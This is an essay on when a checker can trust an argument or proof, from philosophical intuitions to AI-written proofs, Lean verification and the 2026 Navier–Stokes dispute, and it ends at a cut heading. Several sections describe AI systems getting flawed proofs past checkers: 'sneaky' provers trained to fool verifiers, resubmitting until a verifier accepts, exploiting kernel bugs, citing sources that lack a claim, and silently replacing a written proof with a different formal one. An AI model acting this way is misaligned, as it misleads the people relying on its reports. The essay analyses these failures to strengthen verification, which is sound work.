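Many philosophical and moral arguments have premises that nobody can check by measurement or calculation. These premises are often intuitions, judgements that seem true without further argument. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof transferable if a competent reader can become convinced just by considering its steps, without trusting the author, and suggests that some philosophical arguments are transferable too.

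Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the person who will get the job has ten coins in their pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job and, without realising it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but most philosophers judge that he does not know it. A reader who shares this judgement can conclude that the theory is false, whatever they think of Gettier.

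Easwaran contrasts this with experimental philosophy, in which researchers collect many people's intuitions. Shaun Nichols, Stephen Stich and Jonathan Weinberg used such data to argue that intuitions about these cases depend partly on culture and are therefore unreliable. Gettier's premise is the content of an intuition, that Smith does not know, whereas the experimenters' premise is that certain people have certain intuitions. Their readers therefore have to trust them to have run the experiments and reported the results properly.

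This is an advantage of Gettier's argument, but it does not protect the reader from every omission. If people's intuitions about such cases vary with culture, learning this may give a reader reason to be less sure of the premise, but a presenter who knows about the variation can leave it out.

The presenter also chooses which intuition to start from. *One Man's Modus Ponens* mentions a standard argument that if you would pay $3 to clean one bird in front of you after an oil spill, you should be willing to pay much more to clean thousands. A commentator replied that one could just as well argue that if you would pay nothing to save thousands of birds far away, you should not pay $3 for the one in front of you. Both arguments rely on the principle that saving more birds should be worth more money. A presenter can encourage donations by starting with the single bird or discourage them by starting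 with the thousands.

In Easwaran's defence, readers can discover the other argument by thinking, because they already have both intuitions. They couldn't discover seven unpublished drug trials that way. But a reader may not think of the other argument, especially when the presenter is much better at arguing.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander (2013) described a friend in business who complained that he couldn't hire people with the basic skill of believing arguments, which meant accepting the conclusion of a valid argument even when it was unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander came to think that most people are better off without this skill. He had read books of fringe ancient history and found them convincing, then found the rebuttals convincing, and then the replies to the rebuttals. In a field where he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones, he thought it best to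 keep his original view, even if he couldn't refute the argument against it.

A likelihood ratio shows when this policy makes sense. Suppose a skilled arguer can produce an argument that convinces the checker for 99 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false ones. Being convinced then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1, so a convincing argument should raise the checker's probability for a claim from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. If the checker gets better at spotting bad arguments, and the arguer can produce a convincing argument for only 10 per cent of false claims, the ratio is 9.9 and the probability rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

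The most serious objection to Alexander's policy is that it also protects old mistakes. A slaveholder who could not answer the arguments against slavery might have used the policy to justify ignoring them. Alexander could reply that the policy is meant for people who cannot judge the arguments, and that experts should follow them further. But people often misjudge which group they belong to, and the slaveholder had a strong motive to think the arguments were beyond him.

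Easwaran and Alexander can both be right, since a reader who does not have to trust the author must still trust their own judgement. Alexander's caution matters little for the claim that 641 is a factor of 4,294,967,297, because a reader could almost always catch a false factor by dividing. It matters much more for a moral argument with ten plausible premises, whose author has had longer than the reader to look for them. In that case the reader can at least try the argument in reverse, or ask someone who rejects the conclusion which premise they would give up.

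## How far can a checker trust its own reading of a proof?

No omitted fact can defeat a valid proof, but a checker can be wrong about whether the text on the page is a valid proof. The checker's reasoning is roughly "I went through every step and found no mistake, so there is no mistake." This is a defeasible argument with a premise about the checker, and omitted facts can weaken it.

Suppose an eminent mathematician read a 200-page proof and told the presenter about a gap on page 90. The checker has also read page 90 and noticed no gap. The mathematician's report is a good reason to doubt that the steps on that page are valid, but a presenter with a stake in the conclusion may not mention it to the checker.

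### Evidence about the checker

David Hume argued in 1739 that demonstration turns into probability once we take our own fallibility into account. In a passage quoted in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (De Toffoli, 2021), Hume observed that no mathematicians fully trust a result when they first discover it. Their confidence grows each time they go over the proof, grows more when friends approve, and is highest when scholars generally agree.

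The difficulty gets worse as proofs get longer. Viteri and DeDeo (2020) point out in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* that if a reader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing an error at each step, a proof with more than 700 steps is more likely than not to have gone wrong somewhere (0.999⁷⁰⁰ is about 0.496). The arithmetic is the same as for an argument with many doubtful premises, but here the doubt is about the steps.

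A checker can also get evidence that its own reasoning is impaired. You might check a twenty-line proof and then learn that someone put a drug in your coffee that makes people accept invalid steps without noticing. The philosopher David Christensen has used cases of this kind to argue that you should become less confident, even if your reasoning was flawless. Every step may still look obvious to you, but it would also look obvious if the drug had worked. Learning about the drug undercuts the inference from "I found no mistake" to "there is no mistake", but it is not evidence against the theorem itself.

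A text that only looks like a proof can be rebutted too. A mathematician who finds a counterexample to a published theorem knows that the proof fails somewhere, but not where. Easwaran argued in 2015 that a published proof should be detailed enough for readers to trace a counterexample to the faulty step. A presenter who leaves out the details of a hard step makes this more difficult, even if nobody would call those details counterevidence.

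### Why long proofs convince people

Mathematicians are much more confident in theorems with long proofs than Hume's argument seems to allow. One explanation is that they believe someone could rewrite the proof as a formal derivation, in which every step follows a fixed rule. De Toffoli quotes Jeremy Avigad's view that judging a proof correct amounts to judging that such a derivation exists. Pelc (2014) argues in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?* that, given the present state of knowledge, the link between proofs and derivations cannot add to anyone's confidence, because the derivations would be too long.

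Viteri and DeDeo offer another explanation. Most proofs use the same claims at several places, so they form a network rather than a chain. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, a chain of 20 steps fails about 18 per cent of the time. But if those 20 steps are split into two independent chains of 10 that lead to the same conclusion, both chains fail together less than 1 per cent of the time.

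In their model, a simulated reader starts with a slight bias towards believing each claim and keeps reconsidering it. Believing a claim makes the reader more likely to believe the claims that rely on it, and also the claims it relies on. Similarly, a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 reassures us more about its axioms than about the sum. Doubt grows along any one path through the network of claims, but the number of paths can grow just as fast. When the error rate per step falls below some threshold, the reader jumps from uncertainty to near certainty.

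Viteri and DeDeo ran the model on 48 proofs written with Coq, a proof assistant, and on four texts written by people. With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, the reader's belief in the theorem rose above 99 per cent for most of the 48, so the reader was more confident in the whole than in a single step. Belief reached 94 per cent for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, partly because Wiles did not mention every use of a common lemma, and 91 per cent for Spinoza's *Ethics*, a philosophical work laid out like a geometry book.

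The model describes how people come to believe proofs, not whether they should. Viteri and DeDeo warn that a proof with a logical error may still lead to many reasonable-looking conclusions, and so produce the same sudden certainty. They had no collection of invalid proofs to test this on. The benefit of several lines of argument also depends on their independence, since two that rely on the same misreading of a definition fail together. A presenter can make a weak argument more convincing by linking it to many claims that the checker already believes.

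### Errors that experts accept

De Toffoli calls an argument a "simil-proof" if it looks like a proof to the relevant experts. More exactly, other people can follow it, some who have checked all its parts accept it, and it meets the standards of the mathematicians it is addressed to. Some simil-proofs are not proofs. For example:

- In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before someone found the flaw.
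- In 1910 Max Dehn published an argument for a lemma in topology, and others used the lemma to prove further results. Hellmuth Kneser found a serious gap in 1929, and nobody published a correct proof until 1957.
- In 1993 Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A gap came to light within months, and it took him a year of intense work with Richard Taylor to repair it.

On De Toffoli's account, having a simil-proof justifies someone in believing a theorem, even if the argument later turns out to be wrong. This lets her distinguish Kempe, who submitted his work to scrutiny, from a reckless mathematician who shows a bogus proof to nobody. But it also means that a checker can be justified and still be mistaken.

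Having several readers helps, though perhaps less than one might hope. If two readers each miss 10 per cent of flawed proofs and their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of flawed proofs get past both. If they make exactly the same mistakes, 10 per cent still do. De Toffoli doubts that independence is realistic, since mathematicians influence one another.

Referees often don't read every line either. D'Alessandro's *Transferable and Fixable Proofs* cites a survey of journal editors who thought it more important for referees to assess whether a result is new than whether it is correct. About half said referees should check some of the arguments in detail, but not necessarily all. Line Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found that a referee usually asks whether each intermediate result is plausible and could be proved with the tools the author used, then checks line by line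 only the parts that seem surprising or suspicious. This is a sensible way to find an honest mistake, but a presenter who knows about it can put a flaw in a part that looks routine.

### Proofs that need repair

Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell observed that mathematicians accept some proofs that they know contain errors. Their main example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is so long that no single person can check all of it. Group theorists regard the classification as a theorem, although they have been repairing the proof for decades and have not finished. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof fixable if experts could correct its mistakes without significant new mathematics.

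This conflicts with Easwaran's requirement that an acceptable proof be transferable. If a proof contains a serious mistake, a reader cannot become convinced by following its steps, because they must first find the mistake and invent a repair. D'Alessandro therefore keeps only part of the requirement, that a competent reader be able to check each step. The steps need not all be right, but the proof must be corrigible, meaning that it is correct in outline and the mathematical community can repair it.

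Fixability alone would be too weak a test for accepting a flawed proof. D'Alessandro imagines a student who half remembers a textbook proof and writes a few confused lines in an exam. Any teacher could turn those lines into a correct proof, but nobody would accept what the student wrote as a proof. By contrast, Grigori Perelman's papers on the Poincaré conjecture had gaps and some incorrect statements, but his methods were enough to fix them, and he got the credit for the proof.

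D'Alessandro gives two reasons not to demand more. First, checking takes a long time. At several leading journals in 2020, the median time from submission to acceptance was already more than a year and a half. Second, mathematicians rewrite and re-examine the proofs of important results anyway, so serious mistakes in them tend to be found, while mistakes in obscure papers do little harm.

Both are good reasons for mathematicians who trust one another's motives and can wait, but they are much weaker for a checker who has to act on a proof now, or whose presenter wants a particular conclusion believed. Kempe, Dehn and Wiles first gave flawed proofs of theorems that all turned out to be true, so a repair was possible. A presenter arguing for a false conclusion can also write an argument that looks correct in outline, but nobody will be able to repair it.

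### Choosing among flawed proofs

Suppose 80 per cent of presenters submit a sound proof and the rest submit a flawed one. The checker accepts every sound proof and rejects 90 per cent of the flawed ones. Out of 100 submissions, it accepts 80 sound proofs and 2 flawed ones, so the probability that an accepted proof is sound is 80/82, or about 0.98.

Now suppose that a presenter without a sound proof can write 50 flawed drafts and submit one that the checker would accept. If each draft has its own independent 10 per cent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one would is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.995. Almost every presenter without a sound proof now has something that passes, and

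P(sound given accepted) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.995) ≈ 0.80.

The checker is no better off than if it had accepted everything without reading it. The effect is smaller with fewer drafts:

| Flawed drafts available | Chance that at least one would pass | Probability that an accepted proof is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.80 |

This is the same selection effect as in the drug example. If the checker accepts a proof after one draft, the likelihood ratio in favour of its being sound is 1/0.1 = 10. After 50 drafts the ratio is 1/0.995, barely more than 1, so the checker's failure to find a mistake is almost no evidence that the proof is sound.

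The calculation assumes that the presenter can tell in advance which of the drafts would pass, perhaps by testing them on a copy of the checker. A presenter who must choose blindly gains nothing from having 50 drafts. But if the presenter can resubmit after each rejection and the checker doesn't keep count, the result is the same as if the presenter had a copy of the checker.

It also assumes that the drafts pass or fail independently. If all 50 contain the same mistake and the checker reliably spots it, they all fail. But a presenter who learns from each failure could do better than the table's figures. The results also depend on the checker's error rate. A checker that misses only 1 flawed proof in 1,000 would accept at least one of 50 drafts about 5 per cent of the time, and an accepted proof would be sound with probability 0.99. For a short calculation such as dividing by 641, the error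 rate is lower still, and a careful checker can lower it further by repeating the division.

### Proofs written by AI systems

*First Proof* (2026) describes a project in which mathematicians collected ten research questions whose answers they had found but not yet published, so that no system could have seen them. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that systems including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up when experts read them. If only 20 per cent of the proofs a checker receives are sound, and it catches 90 per cent of the flawed ones, it should give a proof it accepts a probability of only 0.71 of being sound.

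OpenAI also gave the questions to a model it was still training. After asking experts, the company said at least six of the model's solutions had a high chance of being correct, but other mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them.

The organisers made the grading more formal for a second batch of ten problems. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems and sent each of the 39 solutions to at least two expert referees, who did not know which system had written it. For seven problems, at least one solution was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. On a problem in metric geometry, no system made substantial progress.

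The referees noticed that the systems tended to write out routine parts in meticulous detail but cover the hardest steps only briefly. In some solutions, the systems justified a key claim by "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain it. One solution to a probability problem depended on a lemma presented as a consequence of published work, but the lemma did not seem to appear in the cited sources, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. A checker who trusted the citations, or who judged the proof by how careful most of it looked, could easily have accepted this solution.

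The grading also used a version of fixability. The referees counted a gap in a solution as minor if they were so confident a mathematician in the field could fill it that they would not need to see it done. A solution could therefore receive a "pass" without being a complete proof.

In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported on a third batch of problems, with points deducted for wrong answers to encourage systems to leave a problem blank when they had no solution. The best system, ProofCouncil, which combines several models, answered nine of the ten problems correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used alone, answered seven. But every solution from a system built on Kimi K3, a model with public weights, contained major errors. How often AI proofs are sound depends heavily on the system, so a checker cannot use one figure for all of them. Ten problems are also too few to estimate the figure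 well for any one system.

We also cannot tell from these results how often the referees were wrong. First Proof measures the systems against the referees' verdicts, so a flawed proof would count as a success if every referee missed the flaw.

A larger release shows how the number of attempts can matter. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines 372 results that OpenAI published in October 2026 after posing about 4,000 open problems to a model. Within days, OpenAI withdrew 3 proofs and repaired 14 others. Only 42 per cent of the results came with a complete certificate from Lean, a proof assistant.

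The number of unsuccessful attempts affects how likely it is that any unchecked proof among the 372 is flawed. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrote a flawed proof for each of 3,600 problems and a filter missed 1 per cent of them. That would leave 36 flawed proofs, or about a tenth of the 372 published. A reader who knew only that the filter catches 99 per cent of flawed proofs would probably expect far fewer.

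### Checkers that don't know the subject

To measure a checker's mistakes, we need questions with known answers. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One language model, the prover, chose an answer and defended it with three to five short claims. Another, the verifier, could accept the argument, reject it, or challenge the claim that looked weakest.

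With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier, 84 per cent of the answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were correct, against 52 per cent of the rest. These percentages imply that Haiku accepted 24 of Sonnet's 46 wrong answers. It therefore caught fewer than half of the errors, far below the 90 per cent in the example above. When GPT-5.4-mini checked GPT-5.4, it accepted only 2 of 44 wrong answers, but it also failed to accept 71 of 154 correct ones. A verifier can avoid accepting most wrong answers by being strict, but it then turns away many good arguments too.

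Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a verifier without subject knowledge can catch broken reasoning but will miss false facts that the prover states confidently. In a chemistry problem, for instance, it can find a wrong sign by checking whether the second step follows from the first. Sedoc and colleagues infer this limit from how well the verdicts separated right answers from wrong ones in different subjects. They did not classify the errors.

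The explanation is plausible, but part of the evidence for it is weak. They point out that GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts separated right from wrong answers much less well in physics than in chemistry. But the figures imply that the model accepted only about one wrong answer in physics. The separation was poor mainly because the model also rejected many correct answers, not because it missed false facts.

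Better evidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions. When Haiku checked Sonnet's answers, those it accepted were correct slightly less often than the others, at 15 per cent against 22 per cent. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged what it vaguely recognised and accepted what it could not evaluate at all. With two stronger models, GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, accepted answers were again correct more often than the rest, at 59 per cent against 31 per cent.

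Different kinds of check can make up for one another's weaknesses. Sedoc and colleagues also asked Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and looked for unanimous answers. In 12 cases all eight answers agreed but were wrong, and the verifier did not accept the answer in 8 of those cases. The verifier helped because the two methods made different mistakes, as we would expect from De Toffoli's point about independence.

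All these tests assume a prover that defends what it takes to be the best answer. Earlier work, by Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI in 2024, also included dishonest provers. They trained "helpful" provers to solve school mathematics problems correctly in a way that a smaller model could check, and "sneaky" provers to write wrong solutions that the smaller model would accept. They also gave solutions to people who had little time to check them. As the provers' training went on, these people judged the helpful provers' solutions more accurately and the sneaky provers' solutions less accurately.

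A prover without such training can still get wrong answers accepted by trying repeatedly. Sedoc and colleagues note that restarting the exchange until the verifier accepts would make its verdict too optimistic, because the answer would have been selected for being accepted. Haiku accepted about half of Sonnet's wrong answers on GPQA at the first attempt. If each new attempt had the same independent chance of being accepted, about 97 per cent of wrong answers would be accepted within five attempts.

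## What does a machine-checked proof leave to trust?

A checker who never overlooked a mistake would reject every flawed draft, even if a presenter wrote fifty of them. Checking a factor by division is nearly that reliable. For example, the number 641 is a certificate for the claim that 4,294,967,297 is composite, meaning that anyone can use it to confirm the claim with a short calculation. Computers let us check claims this way even when the calculation has millions of steps.

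### Certificates

Finding a certificate can be far harder than checking it. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues found the two prime factors of a 250-digit number, using about as much computing as one processor core could do in 2,700 years. A laptop can multiply those factors in well under a second. Similarly, if a proof has 30 steps and there are ten plausible options at each, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences to search blindly, but the checker only has to follow the 30 steps the presenter found.

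A certificate can also show that something does not exist. For example, a presenter can supply the number 3 to show that 641 is prime, meaning that it has no divisors other than 1 and itself. The checker confirms that 3⁶⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 641, while 3³²⁰ and 3¹²⁸ do not. Checking these two smaller powers is enough because 320 and 128 are 640 divided by its prime factors, 2 and 5. It follows that the first 640 powers of 3 leave 640 different remainders, which are the numbers from 1 to 640. No power of 3 shares a factor greater than 1 with 641, so none of these remainders shares one either, and 641 is prime.

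George Necula applied the idea to software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). Suppose a computer's owner wants to be sure that a stranger's program will not read other programs' memory. The owner publishes a safety policy, and the stranger sends a proof along with the program. The computer works out from the program what must be proved to show that the program obeys the policy, and then checks that the attached proof proves it. It doesn't matter who wrote the program or why. If someone alters the program on the way, the old proof will usually fail, and if it still passes, the altered program obeys the policy too.

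However, the proof shows only that the program follows the policy. A program that never reads other programs' memory may still give wrong answers, and the stranger has no duty to mention this.

### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant does the same for mathematics. In Lean, the claim that 4,294,967,297 is composite looks like this:

∃ a b : ℕ, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 4294967297

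In words, the formal statement is that there are natural numbers a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is 4,294,967,297. Its meaning depends on how Lean and its libraries define the natural numbers, "<" and "*".

Readers must also trust the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper about fluid equations with its own Lean library, names the three that Lean users normally allow. Propositional extensionality lets us treat equivalent statements as equal. Choice lets us pick an element from any nonempty collection. Quotient soundness lets us treat related objects as equal once we have grouped them together, as we do with 1/2 and 2/4.

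Lean treats a statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type, called a proof term. Here the proof term consists of the numbers 641 and 6,700,417, with short proofs that both exceed 1 and that their product is 4,294,967,297. The kernel, a small part of Lean, computes the type of the proof term and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement.

People rarely write proof terms by hand. They use commands that build the terms for them, or ask an AI system to do it. Nobody has to trust these tools to be correct, or even honest, because the kernel checks the finished term however it was produced.

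This design goes back to the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began work on Automath, an early language for computer-checked proofs, in the late 1960s. The de Bruijn criterion is that a proof assistant should produce proofs that a small, independent program can check. A sceptic who distrusts Lean's kernel can then use a different checker or write one. Mario Carneiro wrote one called Lean4Lean in 2024. It can check the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the original kernel.

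### What remains to trust

Anyone relying on a machine-checked proof still has to trust the kernel that checks it and the computer that runs the kernel. Checking the proof again with a different kernel on a second computer makes an accidental error much less likely, unless the developers of both kernels misunderstood Lean's rules in the same way.

The checker also takes the axioms as given. A dishonest presenter could add the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so this trick is easy to catch. The list also shows whether the proof uses "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a step without proof.

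Definitions are harder to check because they can differ from what a reader expects. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 is 0, and Lean sets 1 / 0 to 0. A reader who doesn't know these conventions may misread a theorem that relies on them.

Even with sound definitions, the statement can go wrong. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might write it like this:

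∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n → ∃ p q : ℕ, Prime p → Prime q → p + q = n

This statement is trivially true, though it looks like the intended one. The arrow means "if … then", so the statement requires only two numbers p and q such that, if both are prime, they add up to n. If we choose p = 4, which is not prime, the condition fails and nothing remains to prove. The correct version replaces the last two arrows with "∧", which means "and". A kernel will accept a one-line proof of the faulty version because the proof is valid.

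Listing a proof's axioms or rechecking it with a second kernel won't reveal that the formal statement differs from the intended claim. The builder who proved the wrong thing about a bridge had the same problem, and a presenter can exploit it without making a single invalid step. The best protection is for the person checking the proof to write the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof. Otherwise, the checker can test the statement, for example by looking for a trivial proof of it.

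### Where verified results have failed

Kernels do have bugs. In *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, another proof assistant. One bug let users prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement, by defining a data type with more than 255 cases.

An honest mathematician would rarely run into a kernel bug that lets an invalid proof through. An AI system that keeps revising its code until the kernel accepts it is more likely to, because anything the kernel accepts counts as success. Unlike a tired referee's lapse, the bug causes the same error every time, so the system only has to find it once. This is a good reason to check proofs from a long search with a second, independently written kernel.

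Mistranslated statements seem to be much more common. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports discrepancies between the English and Lean versions of more than half the problems in a popular set of 488 competition problems. Some of these were only simplifications, so we can't conclude that half of the formal problems were trivial. But researchers had used the set for years to measure how well AI systems prove theorems.

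In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three programs that spread work across several computers and came with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or sent wrong results to users. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most arose where verified code met unverified code, because the proofs assumed something false about how the rest of the system behaved. The proofs were valid and probably prevented many other bugs, but each depended on premises about the world that no kernel could check. A proof that an AI system is safe would also depend on such premises.

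A library can also compile and contain nothing about its apparent subject. *The Positive Defect Problem* acknowledges that its theorems concern sequences and functions of real numbers, and that the equations of fluid flow come in only through assumptions taken from the literature. A reader who saw only "verified in Lean" beside "Navier–Stokes" could easily think that Lean had checked results about the equations themselves.

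### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most prominent test of these distinctions came in the autumn of 2026 and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians want to know whether, under these equations, a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed within a finite time, which they call blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, made this one of seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each.

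OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that an internal AI system had proved that blow-up can happen. The company released a 166-page manuscript and a proof in Lean.

OpenAI had a stake in the result it presented. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the company set its model to work on all six unsolved Millennium problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had resolved two of them. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* says the rumours were about its competitor Anthropic and argues that OpenAI wanted the prestige. OpenAI declined the prize money and said it wanted to report its AI's progress, but it sells AI models and so gains when people believe in that progress. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest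 problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and the computing cost roughly $6 million to $10 million.

There was also a dispute about credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems with the help of AI. Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had known more about their work than it admitted. On the day of the announcement, Howlett (2026) reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied using any of it. Whether OpenAI used their work affects who deserves credit, but not whether the theorem is true.

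Mathematicians quickly came to believe the result, though they could not follow the manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct because the Lean code had compiled. He also said that the paper "is not written for humans" and failed to distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. James Maynard of Oxford found it very hard to get any understanding out of it. The manuscript was not transferable in practice, in the sense used earlier, since even experts could not become convinced by reading it and relied on Lean's kernel instead.

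### Two proofs under one name

On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof and the manuscript do not match. They distinguish two tasks that people tend to confuse. In the first, someone has already translated a theorem faithfully into Lean, and an AI system has to find a Lean proof with a written proof as a guide. In the second, the AI has to translate every definition, statement and argument in the text into Lean without changing its meaning. Only success at the second task would show that the written proof is correct.

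For example, let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. A flawed proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. The claim about the factors is also wrong, because x − 1 is negative when x is below 1. Bastounis and colleagues gave this argument to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and asked the model to write it as a Lean proof. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof of the theorem. Anyone who took this result as a check on the original argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was valid.

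In a second example, the written proof was correct, but the model still replaced it. The written proof changed to more convenient coordinates to show that a certain sum is non-negative. The Lean version skipped the change of coordinates and showed directly that the sum consists of squares.

An AI system whose only goal is a proof that Lean accepts will keep revising until it has one. If a step in the written proof is wrong, Lean will reject any faithful translation, so the system has to depart from the written proof, and nothing in the procedure requires it to report that it did.

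Bastounis and colleagues found two such mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of the manuscript concerns an equation whose solution may be rougher than its input. To control the first m derivatives of the solution, the manuscript uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so the Lean version proves less. The two arguments also use different infinite sums, with terms that shrink like the third power in the manuscript and the fourth power in Lean.

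The other mismatch concerns a bound on the effect of pressure, in the part of the proof that shows two solutions must be identical. The manuscript's bound depends on one measure of how far the solutions differ, and the Lean bound also depends on a second. Neither bound can easily replace the other. The manuscript derives its bound using a theorem from the literature, whereas the Lean proof uses an easier fact instead. This is a point in favour of the Lean version for anyone who worries about AI systems citing papers for claims the papers do not contain.

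Bastounis and colleagues illustrate both mismatches with replies from GPT-6 Astra, but they had told the model that they were concerned about the translation, and a model might agree with them whether or not the concern was justified. The mismatches are real, however. Bastounis and colleagues also compared the manuscript with the code themselves, and they quote the relevant lines so that others can repeat the comparison. We can't tell how common such mismatches are, because they reported the two they found and did not draw a random sample of lemmas.

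Their finding is an undercutting defeater for the argument "Lean accepted the code, so the manuscript is correct", but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong, either.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, because whether a definition makes sense can depend on questions that no program can answer. This result is about all possible texts, so it leaves open whether people or AI systems can translate a particular 166-page manuscript faithfully. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not avoid the difficulty, since someone would have to check that translation too.

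Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reported in October that OpenAI had confirmed the mismatch. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI said its models might have come up with two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution to the problem, even though it differs from the paper.

### Does the Lean code prove its theorem?

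The Lean proof almost certainly establishes its conclusion. The code compiled, and nobody seems to have reported a forbidden axiom or a relevant kernel bug. Whatever lemmas the proof uses, they were strong enough for that conclusion. The mismatch with the manuscript is irrelevant here because the kernel checks only the Lean proof.

OpenAI had its model try six famous problems and announced a solution to one of them that September. Its failures are also irrelevant to whether that solution is correct, because a valid Lean proof is equally strong after one attempt or a million, provided Lean's kernel is sound.

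### Is that theorem the prize problem?

OpenAI's proof addresses one version of the prize problem. Clay's official statement gives four versions, any of which would qualify for the prize. Two require a proof that smooth flows always last, and the other two that they can break down. The breakdown versions allow an outside force to push the fluid, and OpenAI's proof relies on such a force.

Most experts had been thinking about a fluid with no outside force. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who considers the prize problem solved but thinks the more important question about the equations is still open. Three other mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without a highly contrived force. The statement OpenAI proved was therefore a legitimate target, and OpenAI had not invented it, but it was less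 interesting than many people would assume from the headlines.

On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review, according to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The institute's rules require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to be generally accepted. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming blow-up with no outside force. As of late November, nobody outside the team could fully check the paper because they had not released a file of numerical data needed for a key step.

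### Is the written argument correct?

Nobody has established this. If the Lean theorem is true and matches the manuscript's main theorem, that theorem has no counterexamples, so readers can show that the manuscript's proof is wrong only by finding a bad step. That makes a mistake in the proof harder to notice, and in one sense less serious, since the theorem is still true.

The difference between the manuscript and what Lean verified would still matter to anyone who uses the manuscript for something else. A mathematician might build on the four-derivative bound from Lemma 8.6, believing that Lean had verified it, when Lean had verified only the five-derivative bound. The difference would also matter to people who read the manuscript to learn why the equations blow up.

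Even the proof's general strategy was unclear. At first, people thought OpenAI had followed Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's approach. By mid-October, several groups of experts thought the resemblance was superficial, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符*, a Chinese summary of *Scientific American*'s reporting. One of the mathematicians, Gonzalo Cao-Labora, suggested that OpenAI might have published the proof before understanding it.

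### Bigger proofs and longer statements

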